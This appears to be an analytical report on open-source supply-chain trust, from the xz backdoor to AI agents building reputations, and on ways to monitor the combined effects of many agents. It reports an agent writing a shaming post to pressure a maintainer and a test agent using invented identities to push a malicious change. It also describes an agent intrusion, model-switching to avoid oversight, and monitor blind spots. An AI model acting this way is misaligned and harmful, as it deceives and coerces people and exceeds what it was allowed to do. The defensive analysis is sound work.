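Anyone may read, copy and change the code of an open-source project, and people who send it useful work can end up running it. By contrast, a resident who writes a hundred letters to an air quality board still has no vote on it. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) cites an estimate that 90% of modern applications contain open-source components. Some of the most widely used components depend on a single volunteer.

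### How a stranger becomes a maintainer

Anyone may report a problem in an open-source project or propose a change to its code. GitHub, a website that hosts many of these projects, calls a proposed change a pull request. The project's maintainers merge or reject each one. If a contributor's changes are consistently good, the maintainers may grant commit access, which is permission to change the code directly. Later they may also grant the right to publish releases, the finished versions that other people install. In a small project, one person may make both decisions.

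*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 pull requests, which found that a contributor's earlier dealings with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. Relying on trust is a reasonable shortcut for a busy volunteer, since someone whose last twenty changes were good will probably send another good one, but it fails when the contributor has been building a good record in order to get a harmful change accepted.

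### Jia Tan and xz Utils

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 packages in the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009 as an unpaid hobby.

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small settings file for text editors, then more patches. The programmer Russ Cox judges in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) that the patches look fine even in retrospect. The following April, a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the project's mailing list about the delay in accepting one of Tan's patches, although Collin had already accepted four others. A "Dennis Ens" joined in a month later. Collin explained that he had long-term mental health problems and that Tan might take on a bigger role. Ens said he was sorry to hear it,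 "but the community desires more". By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

Cox lists seven messages from Kumar and Ens over two months. Many of the addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, so they were probably fakes meant to get Tan more control. Cox concludes that the messages worked, and they probably helped, but Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, the day of Ens's first message and before most of the complaints. Collin was exhausted and had one capable helper, so he had good reason to share the work anyway. Seven messages are very few compared with the 20,000 emails in Southern California, but only one person needed persuading.

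By December 2022, Tan was merging changes directly. Cox dates Tan's first release to March 2023, though Przymus and Durieux put it three months earlier. The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan, as a co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval. Tan also announced releases, answered users' questions and set up a problem-reporting form that gave Tan's own email address. Most of Tan's contributions were documentation and translations, some apparently produced by automatic translation tools.

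In February 2024, Tan published a release with a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many Linux servers. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirmed that Tan had created and signed both affected releases. After the newer one came out, accounts with no other history pressed Debian to adopt it. The backdoor had reached only test versions of Debian and Red Hat's systems when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were using too much processing power. Freund (2024) made the problem public on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anybody used the backdoor.

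Collin then had to review more than two years of Tan's work. Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious commits (recorded changes to the code), all from 2024. For comparison, Tan wrote more than 500 patches across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025).

Publishing the backdoored release was harmful and required high privilege, but most of the steps towards it were harmless in themselves and open to anyone, such as sending a patch, commenting on someone else's or complaining on a mailing list. Even a perfect reviewer would have accepted Tan's early patches, because they were good. A least-privilege policy would not have helped much either, because someone who handles releases needs the right to publish them. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) treats building trust as the first stage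 of the attack. The 2022 emails fit that reading, but Tan's real identity is unknown and the plan could have formed after the first patch.

### Agents with a record of accepted work

The xz attack didn't require AI agents, but agents now do the same kinds of small jobs in large numbers. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined more than 33,000 pull requests from five coding agents. Maintainers merged changes to documentation, automated checks and build settings most often, and performance improvements and bug fixes least often. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found acceptance rates ranging from 45% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. For documentation, Codex's rate was 92%.

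So agents do well at the kind of work that made up much of Tan's record. Most presumably work for developers with ordinary purposes, and having contributions accepted doesn't by itself give them access. Agents also do worse than people on average. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison in which maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than human-written ones by the same authors in the same projects.

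The "Kai Gritun" account looks more like an effort to build a reputation. A CSO Online article from February 2026, reposted on longform.social, reports that the account opened pull requests in 95 code repositories and got 23 commits into 22 projects. Some of these projects are important to much of the web. The account's GitHub profile did not identify it as an AI agent, and one person it contacted found out only because it emailed him. The account advertised paid help with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents with little supervision, so its owner may have wanted only customers. Whatever the owner wanted, a maintainer deciding whether to trust the account would see the same list of accepted work.

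### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, another OpenClaw agent, "MJ Rathbun", proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular charting program. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human to understand each change. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh described the post in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

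The agent's attempt to pressure Shambaugh failed, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to merge anyway. But by Shambaugh's rough count, about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its blog rather than his account. People who comment on such disputes aren't a representative sample, but a less confident maintainer might still have given in to avoid the argument.

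The agent's anonymous operator came forward days later. In The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he says he neither ordered the post nor read it before it went up. He had scheduled the agent to find projects and open pull requests, and its personality file included an instruction not to back down. Nobody can check his account fully, though Shambaugh believes it. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

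### A real maintainer in a security test

The closest parallel to the xz emails comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

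In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, then used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused after a student, Sinan Can Demir, warned him about the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir thought the invented identities were real people and briefly doubted his conclusion when two of them disagreed with him. He then tested the code again and confirmed that he was right.

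Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had given it open internet access and switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible. AISI can't say how far the agent understood that the people were real. The incident shows that a model can arrive at this tactic by itself under those conditions, but not how often an agent in ordinary use would try it.

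### What changes when the contributor is an agent

The main difference documented so far is how many projects one contributor can approach at once. *Morning Later* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's blog, lists open pull requests in seven projects besides matplotlib, and Kai Gritun's account reached 95 projects. Tan also worked on several projects but concentrated on xz. Agents' contacts have been much shallower. Twenty-three commits across 22 projects is about one each, which is unlikely to make anyone a maintainer.

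An agent that could keep up deeper relationships with many projects would have far better odds than a person of gaining release rights in at least one. Suppose, using an invented figure, that two years of steady, useful work gives a newcomer a 2% chance of getting those rights in a small project. A person who can manage three projects would have about a 6% chance of succeeding in at least one. An agent working on 200 could expect to succeed in about four. Maintainers who noticed one name in 200 projects might become suspicious, but a human attacker working alone could not keep up steady work on that many.

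None of the agents described here came close to Tan's two years, so it is an inference that an agent could sustain such a long effort. Rathbun ran on a schedule and kept notes between sessions, so an agent could in principle continue for years if its operator kept paying and each new model continued the plan. The AISI agent took four days at most and never built trust first, which may be one reason it failed.

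The claim that each contribution takes little effort is also an inference, since these sources don't measure it. Przymus and Durieux note that Tan already used grammar checkers and other tools to find easy things to fix, and they expect language models to make such work easier. Checking contributions does not get easier at the same rate. Shambaugh had spent more time describing and testing the matplotlib improvement than he would have needed to write it, because he wanted a human beginner to learn from it.

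The AISI case shows an agent creating new identities, which people can also do, as the xz emails suggest. A new identity has no track record, so extra accounts are less useful for earning access than for making a demand look popular, as when one extra voice gave Demir a moment of doubt.

Agents may also make attacks like Tan's easier without anyone intending it. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that AI-written security reports, many of them vague or wrong, are flooding maintainers' inboxes. If these reports wear out enough volunteers, more maintainers will be in Collin's position, overworked and offered help by a stranger. No documented attack has happened this way, but an agent would be permitted to send each of these reports, and its owner may have meant well.

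### Defences that newcomers pay for

Projects have begun to write policies on AI contributions. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 of these policies, most of them from very popular projects. They found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, usually with conditions, and 14.9% forbid it. Some projects that accept AI-written code still ban unsupervised agents.

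Nearly half of the policies (48.8%) require contributors to disclose their use of AI. An honest newcomer can do this in a sentence or two, and maintainers then know which contributions to check more closely. The requirement does little against somebody who is prepared to lie, and it would have missed Tan, who may have had no AI use to disclose. The policies' definitions also leave gaps. Under the policy of the game engine Godot, changes under 15 lines are presumed trivial, so a contributor could build a long record of tiny fixes without any of them counting as substantial.

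Limits on new contributors have bigger drawbacks. One project in the sample asks people to keep no more than three pull requests open at a time, which a beginner can easily follow. But an agent that opens one request in each of 95 projects would never reach that cap. PocketBase, a database program, temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from anyone who wasn't already a collaborator. That keeps out unwanted agents, but also honest outsiders, who can only open a discussion and link to a proposed fix. The terminal program Ghostty puts people who send bad AI work on a public list that other projects may use, so a student's clumsy first attempt could count against them for years. Hora and colleagues say it is unclear whether such measures are good for projects in the long run.

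None of these limits would have stopped Tan for long, because a patient contributor soon stops being new. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) tries to detect suspicious patterns of behaviour, but when attackers are rare, even an accurate detector flags mostly honest people. If one newcomer in 100,000 is an attacker and a detector wrongly flags only 1% of the honest ones, it will flag about 1,000 innocent people for every attacker. Przymus and Durieux found that much of what looks odd about Tan in hindsight also describes an enthusiastic, skilled volunteer. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that nobody gains a reputation from a program's work. That would place little burden on newcomers, but it again depends on knowing which changes were automated.

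Requiring a second reviewer applies separation of duty to code. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes review by several parties, so that users need not trust any single maintainer. In xz, though, the obvious second reviewer was Tan. To follow the rule, the project would have needed a third person, or Collin would have had to check every release himself, which was the kind of work he was trying to hand over. Requiring two approvals for every change would also slow down newcomers' contributions.

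Projects could avoid most of that burden by requiring the second check only for releases and for grants of new rights. Beginners could still correct typos as they do now, but even a contributor with a good two-year record would need someone else's approval to publish a release. Reproducible builds, which let outsiders confirm that a release matches the public code, would make this check easier. Small projects would still have to find a second person, and a maintainer as overworked as Collin may need paid help to do so.

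## How to monitor combined effects

Since 1987, American banks have had to watch for small cash transactions that add up to a large one. A bank reports every cash transaction over $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports for investigators. Customers could avoid a report by making several smaller deposits, so the Treasury told banks to add related transactions together, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog. A monitor of AI agents would face many of the same problems.

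### Adding up a day's cash

The current rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and either the cash in or the cash out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, confirms that the total must cover all of a bank's domestic branches. So if a customer deposits $4,000 at each of three branches on Monday, the bank has to report $12,000. But if she deposits $6,000 at each of two banks, neither has to report anything.

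She could also make the three deposits on different days, and no daily total would exceed $10,000. But if she does this to avoid a report, she commits a crime called structuring, even if she earned the money honestly. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, such as a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

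In guidance for banks, FinCEN (2025) explains that structuring can involve several people, banks and days. A bank that suspects it must file a suspicious activity report if the transactions total at least $5,000. Amounts just under $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require a report, since a shop may simply take in about $9,500 every Friday.

The system produces far more reports than anyone reads. GAO found that banks and other businesses filed about 167 million cash reports in the ten fiscal years to 2023, and that law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal, though some agencies also search copies on their own systems. One reason there are so many reports is that the threshold has not changed since 1972. If it had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports every year since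 2014. A Senate bill would raise the threshold to $30,000 (*Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape*, press release from Senator Kennedy's office, 2025). In July 2026, members of Congress were still asking for an increase (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026).

A report of a large deposit is not an accusation, so most unread reports are not strictly false alarms, but few investigations start from one. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN received 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, about 1.25 million of which mentioned structuring. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency opened 11.7% of that year's cases because of a report of some kind. Of those cases, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a cash report, so cash reports started only about 1% of all cases. But the main subject appeared in a cash report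 in two thirds of all the cases they opened, so cash reports were much more useful for looking up a suspect than for finding one.

Adding transactions together also creates confusion. Some banks told GAO that they record who makes a deposit of $500 or more, while others said they do so only above $10,000, because they read the rule differently. One large bank had seen combined reports with more than 750 parties. Investigators said such reports may mix unrelated transactions and make the money harder to follow.

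A calendar service could count invitations much as a bank counts cash, but a monitor would have to estimate their combined effect. Invitations don't have a fixed value as dollars do, so 5,000 of them might change 50 people's plans or nobody's.

### How much data a small effect needs

Suppose 17.3% of people in a comparison group keep an appointment, and 18.7% of those who got a reminder do. Chance alone would produce some difference between the groups. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance difference, and for two groups of n people each it is about

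√(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the overall rate, here 18%. With 1,000 people per group, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so the rise of 1.4 points is only about 0.8 standard errors. If the reminder did nothing, about four trials in ten would still show a gap at least that large in one direction or the other. With 10,000 people per group, the same rise is 2.6 standard errors, which chance would match in only about one trial in 100.

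Ten times as many people gave about 3.2 times as much evidence because evidence for a steady shift grows with the square root of the number of observations. Each new person adds the same small amount to the total effect on average, while random differences between people partly cancel. If the imagined assistant's million users were split evenly, the rise would be about 18 standard errors. The company that runs the assistant could hardly miss the effect if it looked, but a user who compared experiences with a few friends would have almost no chance of finding it.

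With that much data, even a trivial difference of 0.2 points would reach 2.6 standard errors, so a monitor needs a minimum effect size as well as a test against chance. The formula assumes that people act independently, so it does not apply if a company reminds everyone in one town and nobody in another.

### An alarm for slow changes

A monitor has to check its figures every day. If it raises an alarm whenever a figure is high enough to occur by chance one day in 20, it will raise about 18 false alarms a year. It may still miss a lasting rise that is too small to stand out on any single day.

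The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for inspecting factory output, handles this better by remembering small excesses. It keeps a running score:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is today's figure, m is the normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half the size of the rise to be detected. The score rises on days when x_t is above m + k and falls on days when it is below, but never drops below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit, h.

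Suppose a calendar service normally handles 100 invitations a day to a town's public meetings, with a standard deviation of 10. It sets k at 5 and h at 40.

| Day | Invitations | Invitations − m − k | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 98 | −7 | 0 |
| 3 | 112 | +7 | 7 |
| 4 | 115 | +10 | 17 |
| 5 | 109 | +4 | 21 |
| 6 | 118 | +13 | 34 |
| 7 | 114 | +9 | 43 |

The alarm sounds on day 7, although no day was two standard deviations above normal. If the daily figures are independent and follow a bell curve, these settings give a false alarm about once every 336 days and detect a lasting rise of 10 invitations a day after about eight days on average. That works well for one town, but a service that watched 1,000 towns would get about three false alarms a day. Raising h to 50 would reduce this to about one a day, but detection would take about ten days.

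The hardest part is choosing the average, m. Invitations rise before elections and fall in August, so a fixed average would cause seasonal false alarms. If the service instead recalculates the average from recent weeks, a slow enough increase will raise the average too and go undetected. The test also detects only changes. An assistant that had favoured work calls over community meetings since its launch would never trigger it, because there would be no earlier period without the slant to compare against.

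### Totals per owner

The most direct use of the banks' method is to add up what one owner does across all their accounts. A rate limit on each agent would not stop an operator with 1,000 accounts, but a limit on the accounts' combined activity might. If a platform could tell that the 10,000 social media accounts bought by the Israeli company IntelEye belonged to one customer, it could assess their activity as a whole.

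The banking rule counts cash both by the person who hands it over and by the person it is for. A monitor of agents could likewise count messages both by who runs the agent and by the event or proposal they concern. If a million users' assistants each send one invitation to the same public meeting, the total for each user is one, but the total for the meeting is a million. The monitor could detect the overcrowding from the second total, even if nobody had planned it.

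It would also flag a popular concert. Neither count would detect the assistants that put work calls first, because their actions affect a different meeting for each user and have no common target. Totals also measure activity rather than its effect.

### Unlikely coincidences

When a platform doesn't know who owns its accounts, it can look for accounts that behave too much alike. Suppose 10,000 accounts each share 20 links, picked at random from the 1,000 circulating in a given week. Any two accounts would have 0.4 links in common on average. But the accounts form about 50 million pairs, so flagging every pair with five or more links in common would produce about 1,200 false alarms. If the platform flagged only pairs with at least eight links in common, the chance of even one false alarm would be about 3%.

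Supporters of the same football club or members of the same union will share many of the same links within an hour of each other without anyone directing them. A calculation that assumes people pick links at random will flag this sharing as suspicious. Platforms can instead compare a group with similar real communities, but they then have to decide which communities are similar.

AI agents make coordination detection more prone to both misses and false alarms. An operator's agents can word every post differently, so text matching finds less than it used to, although the accounts may still favour the same targets or post at the same times. Assistants that run on one model may also behave alike without any common direction. For example, a million of them might send their users' messages at nine on Monday morning without being part of a fake account network. Coordination detection also needs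 several accounts to compare, so it would probably have missed Jia Tan's two years of useful patches.

### Summaries of many sessions

An AI company can see far more than a platform can, because it has the instructions given to its models as well as the results. But it can't have people read millions of conversations, and users would object if it did. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries, and describes each group without the private details. It leaves out groups that contain too few people. Analysts can see, for example, that many users are asking for help with a certain kind of letter, but not who those users are.

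Anthropic reported that Clio exposed a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines. The pattern across accounts violated the company's usage policy, although no single conversation did. This is good evidence that summaries can reveal combined patterns that checks on single actions would miss, but it is only one example, and the company that built the system chose it.

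Anthropic uses a related method, hierarchical summarisation, to monitor agents that operate computers. A model summarises each session, and then a model summarises those summaries. One click on an advertisement is unremarkable, but a summary of 5,000 sessions that only click on advertisements would describe a click farm.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can monitor agents carrying out harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall. The monitors' average accuracy was 77%, and hierarchical summarisation improved performance by up to 13%. The monitors used models from 2024 and 2025, and current models may well do better. But every task in the test was harmful by itself. An invitation campaign would be harder to detect, because each session would be harmless and the monitor would have to spot the problem from the number of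 sessions.

Every summary also leaves out some detail, which can easily include a small slant. If an assistant makes 10,000 letters to a council slightly more favourable to a development, each summary will probably read "helped a resident write to the council". The rule that hides small groups protects privacy, but it could also hide a campaign as small as the 85-letter one in the Bay Area.

### Leaving some people untouched

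A comparison group measures what the assistant's activity changed, whereas the other methods look for suspicious activity. The company could switch off the assistant's meeting suggestions for a random 1% of its million users and compare the share of each group that goes to meetings. With groups of 10,000 and 990,000, a rise of 1.4 percentage points from about 17% would be about 3.6 standard errors. The comparison would detect the effect even if nobody had intended it or thought the suggestions were suspicious.

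If the company counts only clicks, a comparison group will show only whether its product changes clicks. If it counts visits to one clinic, it may record an increase when people have simply gone there instead of somewhere else, a mistake UCLA Health would have made with its vaccine reminders. Measuring the right outcome often requires someone else's records, and the company may prefer not to ask for evidence that its product changes how people vote.

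If the feature's effects spread between friends, as those of Facebook's voting messages seem to have done, the measured effect would be too small. Switching off the feature for whole towns would reduce this problem but require a large number of towns. No comparison group can show whether 20,000 emails changed the South Coast board's vote, because there was only one such board and it voted on those rules once.

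Someone in the untouched group may also lose a useful feature. That seems acceptable for meeting suggestions but much less acceptable for medication reminders.

Used together, the methods make up for some of one another's limitations. Totals and coincidences take few enough resources to check every day, summaries can help explain what caused an alarm, and a comparison group, which takes longer, can show whether it mattered.

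### A budget for influence

If a company could measure combined effects, it could also limit them with a budget. Differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person, already works this way. An organisation adds random noise to each statistic so that including or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. At an ε of 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, and an observer learns very little. But the values of ε add up, so after 20 such statistics the total is 2 and the factor could be as high as 7.4. The organisation sets a limit on the total in advance and stops publishing when it reaches that limit.

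An influence budget would apply the same idea to agents. A company could cap the number of people its agents bring to a public meeting at 50, instead of capping the invitations they send at 5,000. If better wording then doubled the response rate from 1% to 2%, the agents could send only 2,500 invitations. Under a fixed cap on invitations, the company would gain influence by improving its messages.

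Differential privacy is an imperfect analogy for two reasons. An organisation using it controls the noise and can prove the worst case before publishing anything, but nobody can prove how strongly people will react to a message. Adding the values of ε also gives a reliable upper limit on total privacy loss, whereas the combined effect of two reminders may be smaller or larger than the sum of their separate effects.

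There is also no agreed unit of influence. Studies measure it in anything from percentage points of vaccination uptake to degrees of warmth towards a political party. If every changed decision counted equally, 14,000 kept appointments would use up 7,000 times as much of the budget as two changed votes on an air quality board. Weighting decisions by importance would correct this, but people would reasonably disagree about the weights. They would also disagree about whether to count a reminder that helps someone do what they already wanted.

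Separate budgets for separate outcomes are more realistic. A company could set one limit for attendance at public meetings and another for messages to a public body, without having to convert one into the other.

### Failures that appear only in groups

Most safety tests examine one agent at a time. Two studies from late 2026 suggest that such tests can miss a lot. The first, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model).

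One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each costs $1,445 on average. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept in order to save money.

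Teams accepted many more. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about 1 point. On a second job, a news recommender that had to balance limiting misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither testing a single agent nor testing a team on a different job would have predicted these gaps.

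Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer completed its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data or to fix the harm when they noticed it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis job. They explained much less of the gap on the recommender, and only one model showed a consistent contribution from them there.

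Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety goals with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's work. Monitoring may also need someone responsible for the combined effect, because a security team that checks permissions and a product team that counts clicks can each do their job well and still miss it. But the study does not test this, and its teams had a shared task and a manager, which a million people's assistants do not have.

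The other study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), is closer to that situation because each agent works for a different person. It compared groups of such agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, in 77 scenarios where people had to share something scarce. In one set, urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic whose calendar was full. An agent had to move a routine patient, book the urgent one and find the displaced patient another time.

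When the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, separate agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol managed this for 56.9% of patients, compared with 92.6% for the coordinator. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap shrank, with 92.8% for the separate agents and 96.8% for the coordinator. Being able to message each other did not improve the agents' results for four of the five models, though agents that could not send messages still shared the calendar and patient notes. Better instructions raised Claude Opus 5's groups from 70.5% to 95.3% across all the clinic scenarios, which was better than its coordinator's 84.3%.

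In another set, personal assistants shared a group order or booking, and one user had a special request. An agent would often complete the order before reading the message about that request. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5's agents then honoured the request in 73.1% of cases, compared with 45.5% in reruns without the check. The check was part of the shared ordering system, where all the agents' actions came together. A calendar service or a public body's inbox also receives actions from many agents, so it may be a better place to count those actions than the agents themselves.

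Neither study measured influence on a population. The failures were missed patients and wrong orders, and the researchers had designed the tasks so that not everyone could get what they wanted. The studies are still relevant because they show that a group can do badly even when each agent's behavior looks reasonable.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives a clean example of this. Groups of nine agents chose between services, and each agent's instructions included a random number. In one condition, all nine members of a group got the same number, and in another they got different ones. The full set of numbers and instructions was identical in both, so only the grouping changed. In two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly.

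Suppose nine agents each toss their own coin to choose between two services. Each service will usually get about half the requests. If all nine follow the same coin, one service will get nine requests and the other none. Over many tosses, every agent still picks each service about half the time, so a monitor that examined agents separately, or pooled all their choices, would find no difference. To detect the shared coin, it would have to record which choices happened together.

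### Who owns the agent?

Adding up agents' actions by owner requires knowing who owns each agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) points out that the evidence is usually split. If an agent floods a website with messages, the website can't see whose account is paying for the model, and the AI company that can see the account can't see what the agent did on the website. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two companies investigated separately, and the attack was traced to OpenAI only when their investigations connected.

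Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link an agent's activity to the session behind it in an AI company's logs. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker in something the agent will read, such as an invented reference number in a reply. It then gives the AI company the marker and a narrow time window, and the company searches its logs from that window for sessions containing the marker. In tests where the agent's operator was not trying to hide, this method found the right session almost every time.

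The method works better for a single misbehaving agent than for a large campaign. Sorting 10,000 accounts by owner would require getting a marker to each one, or at least to a good sample. An operator who switches between AI companies, as MJ Rathbun's did, would show up as several unconnected customers. The method also requires a company to host the model and keep logs, so it could not trace downloaded models, like those in the Iranian and Chinese campaigns, if they ran on the operator's own computers.

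### Sharing totals without sharing people

Campaigns spread over several platforms are statistically harder to detect because each platform has a smaller sample. Suppose the trial with 10,000 people per group were split evenly across ten platforms. Each platform would have 1,000 people per group and would find a rise of about 0.8 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance. If the platforms pooled their data, they would find a rise of 2.6 standard errors.

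Platforms could combine this evidence without exchanging personal records. Each would need to share only four numbers: how many people were in each of the two groups, and how many in each group acted. The platforms would have to agree on what to measure, and people who use several platforms would be counted more than once.

Calculating totals per owner requires someone to identify which accounts on different services belong to the same person. The resulting database would show which causes people support and whose meetings they attend, and almost everyone in it would have done nothing wrong. A government could use it to find its critics. The millions of cash reports that nobody opens pose a milder version of the same problem, since each one contains a customer's name and address.

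Counting by event is less intrusive. A calendar service could publish how many invitations agents had sent to a meeting without naming any sender or guest. With differential privacy at an ε of 0.1, and each person counted at most once, the noise would typically be about 14 invitations. That hardly matters for a total of 5,000, but it would obscure a campaign of 20. Even without names, the total can be sensitive if the meeting is a support group in a small town.

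A monitor also has to account for lawful coordination, such as a union asking 5,000 members to write to a minister on the same day. Under US law, splitting deposits is a crime if the customer's purpose is to evade a cash report, but a pattern of messages rarely reveals a purpose. Even when the purpose is clear, there is nothing wrong with organising people to influence a decision.

The response to an alarm can therefore matter as much as its accuracy. A bank that reports a cash deposit still accepts it. Similarly, a platform could ask the organisers of a large campaign to identify themselves, or tell the minister that 5,000 letters came through one organisation, without blocking any of them. If the alarm was mistaken, the union would have to explain itself but could continue its campaign.

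### What EU law requires

Two European Union laws deal with such effects. The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each must assess its service's systemic risks, including risks to elections, public debate and public health. It must consider deliberate manipulation of the service, including through fake accounts and automation, and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and approved researchers can request data to study the risks.

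The AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers effects on groups as well as individuals. But it would normally not cover honest reminders or polite invitations, no matter how many agents sent them.

The same law requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how they can comply. Every company that signs it must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code describes as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That would cover a campaign aimed at a million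 voters or at a dozen board members.

Both laws make each company responsible for its own service or model. Neither sets a unit for measuring influence or requires companies to keep an untouched comparison group or add up effects across platforms. The platform duties apply to services that spread content to the public, so they would not cover a campaign that reached a public board entirely by email.
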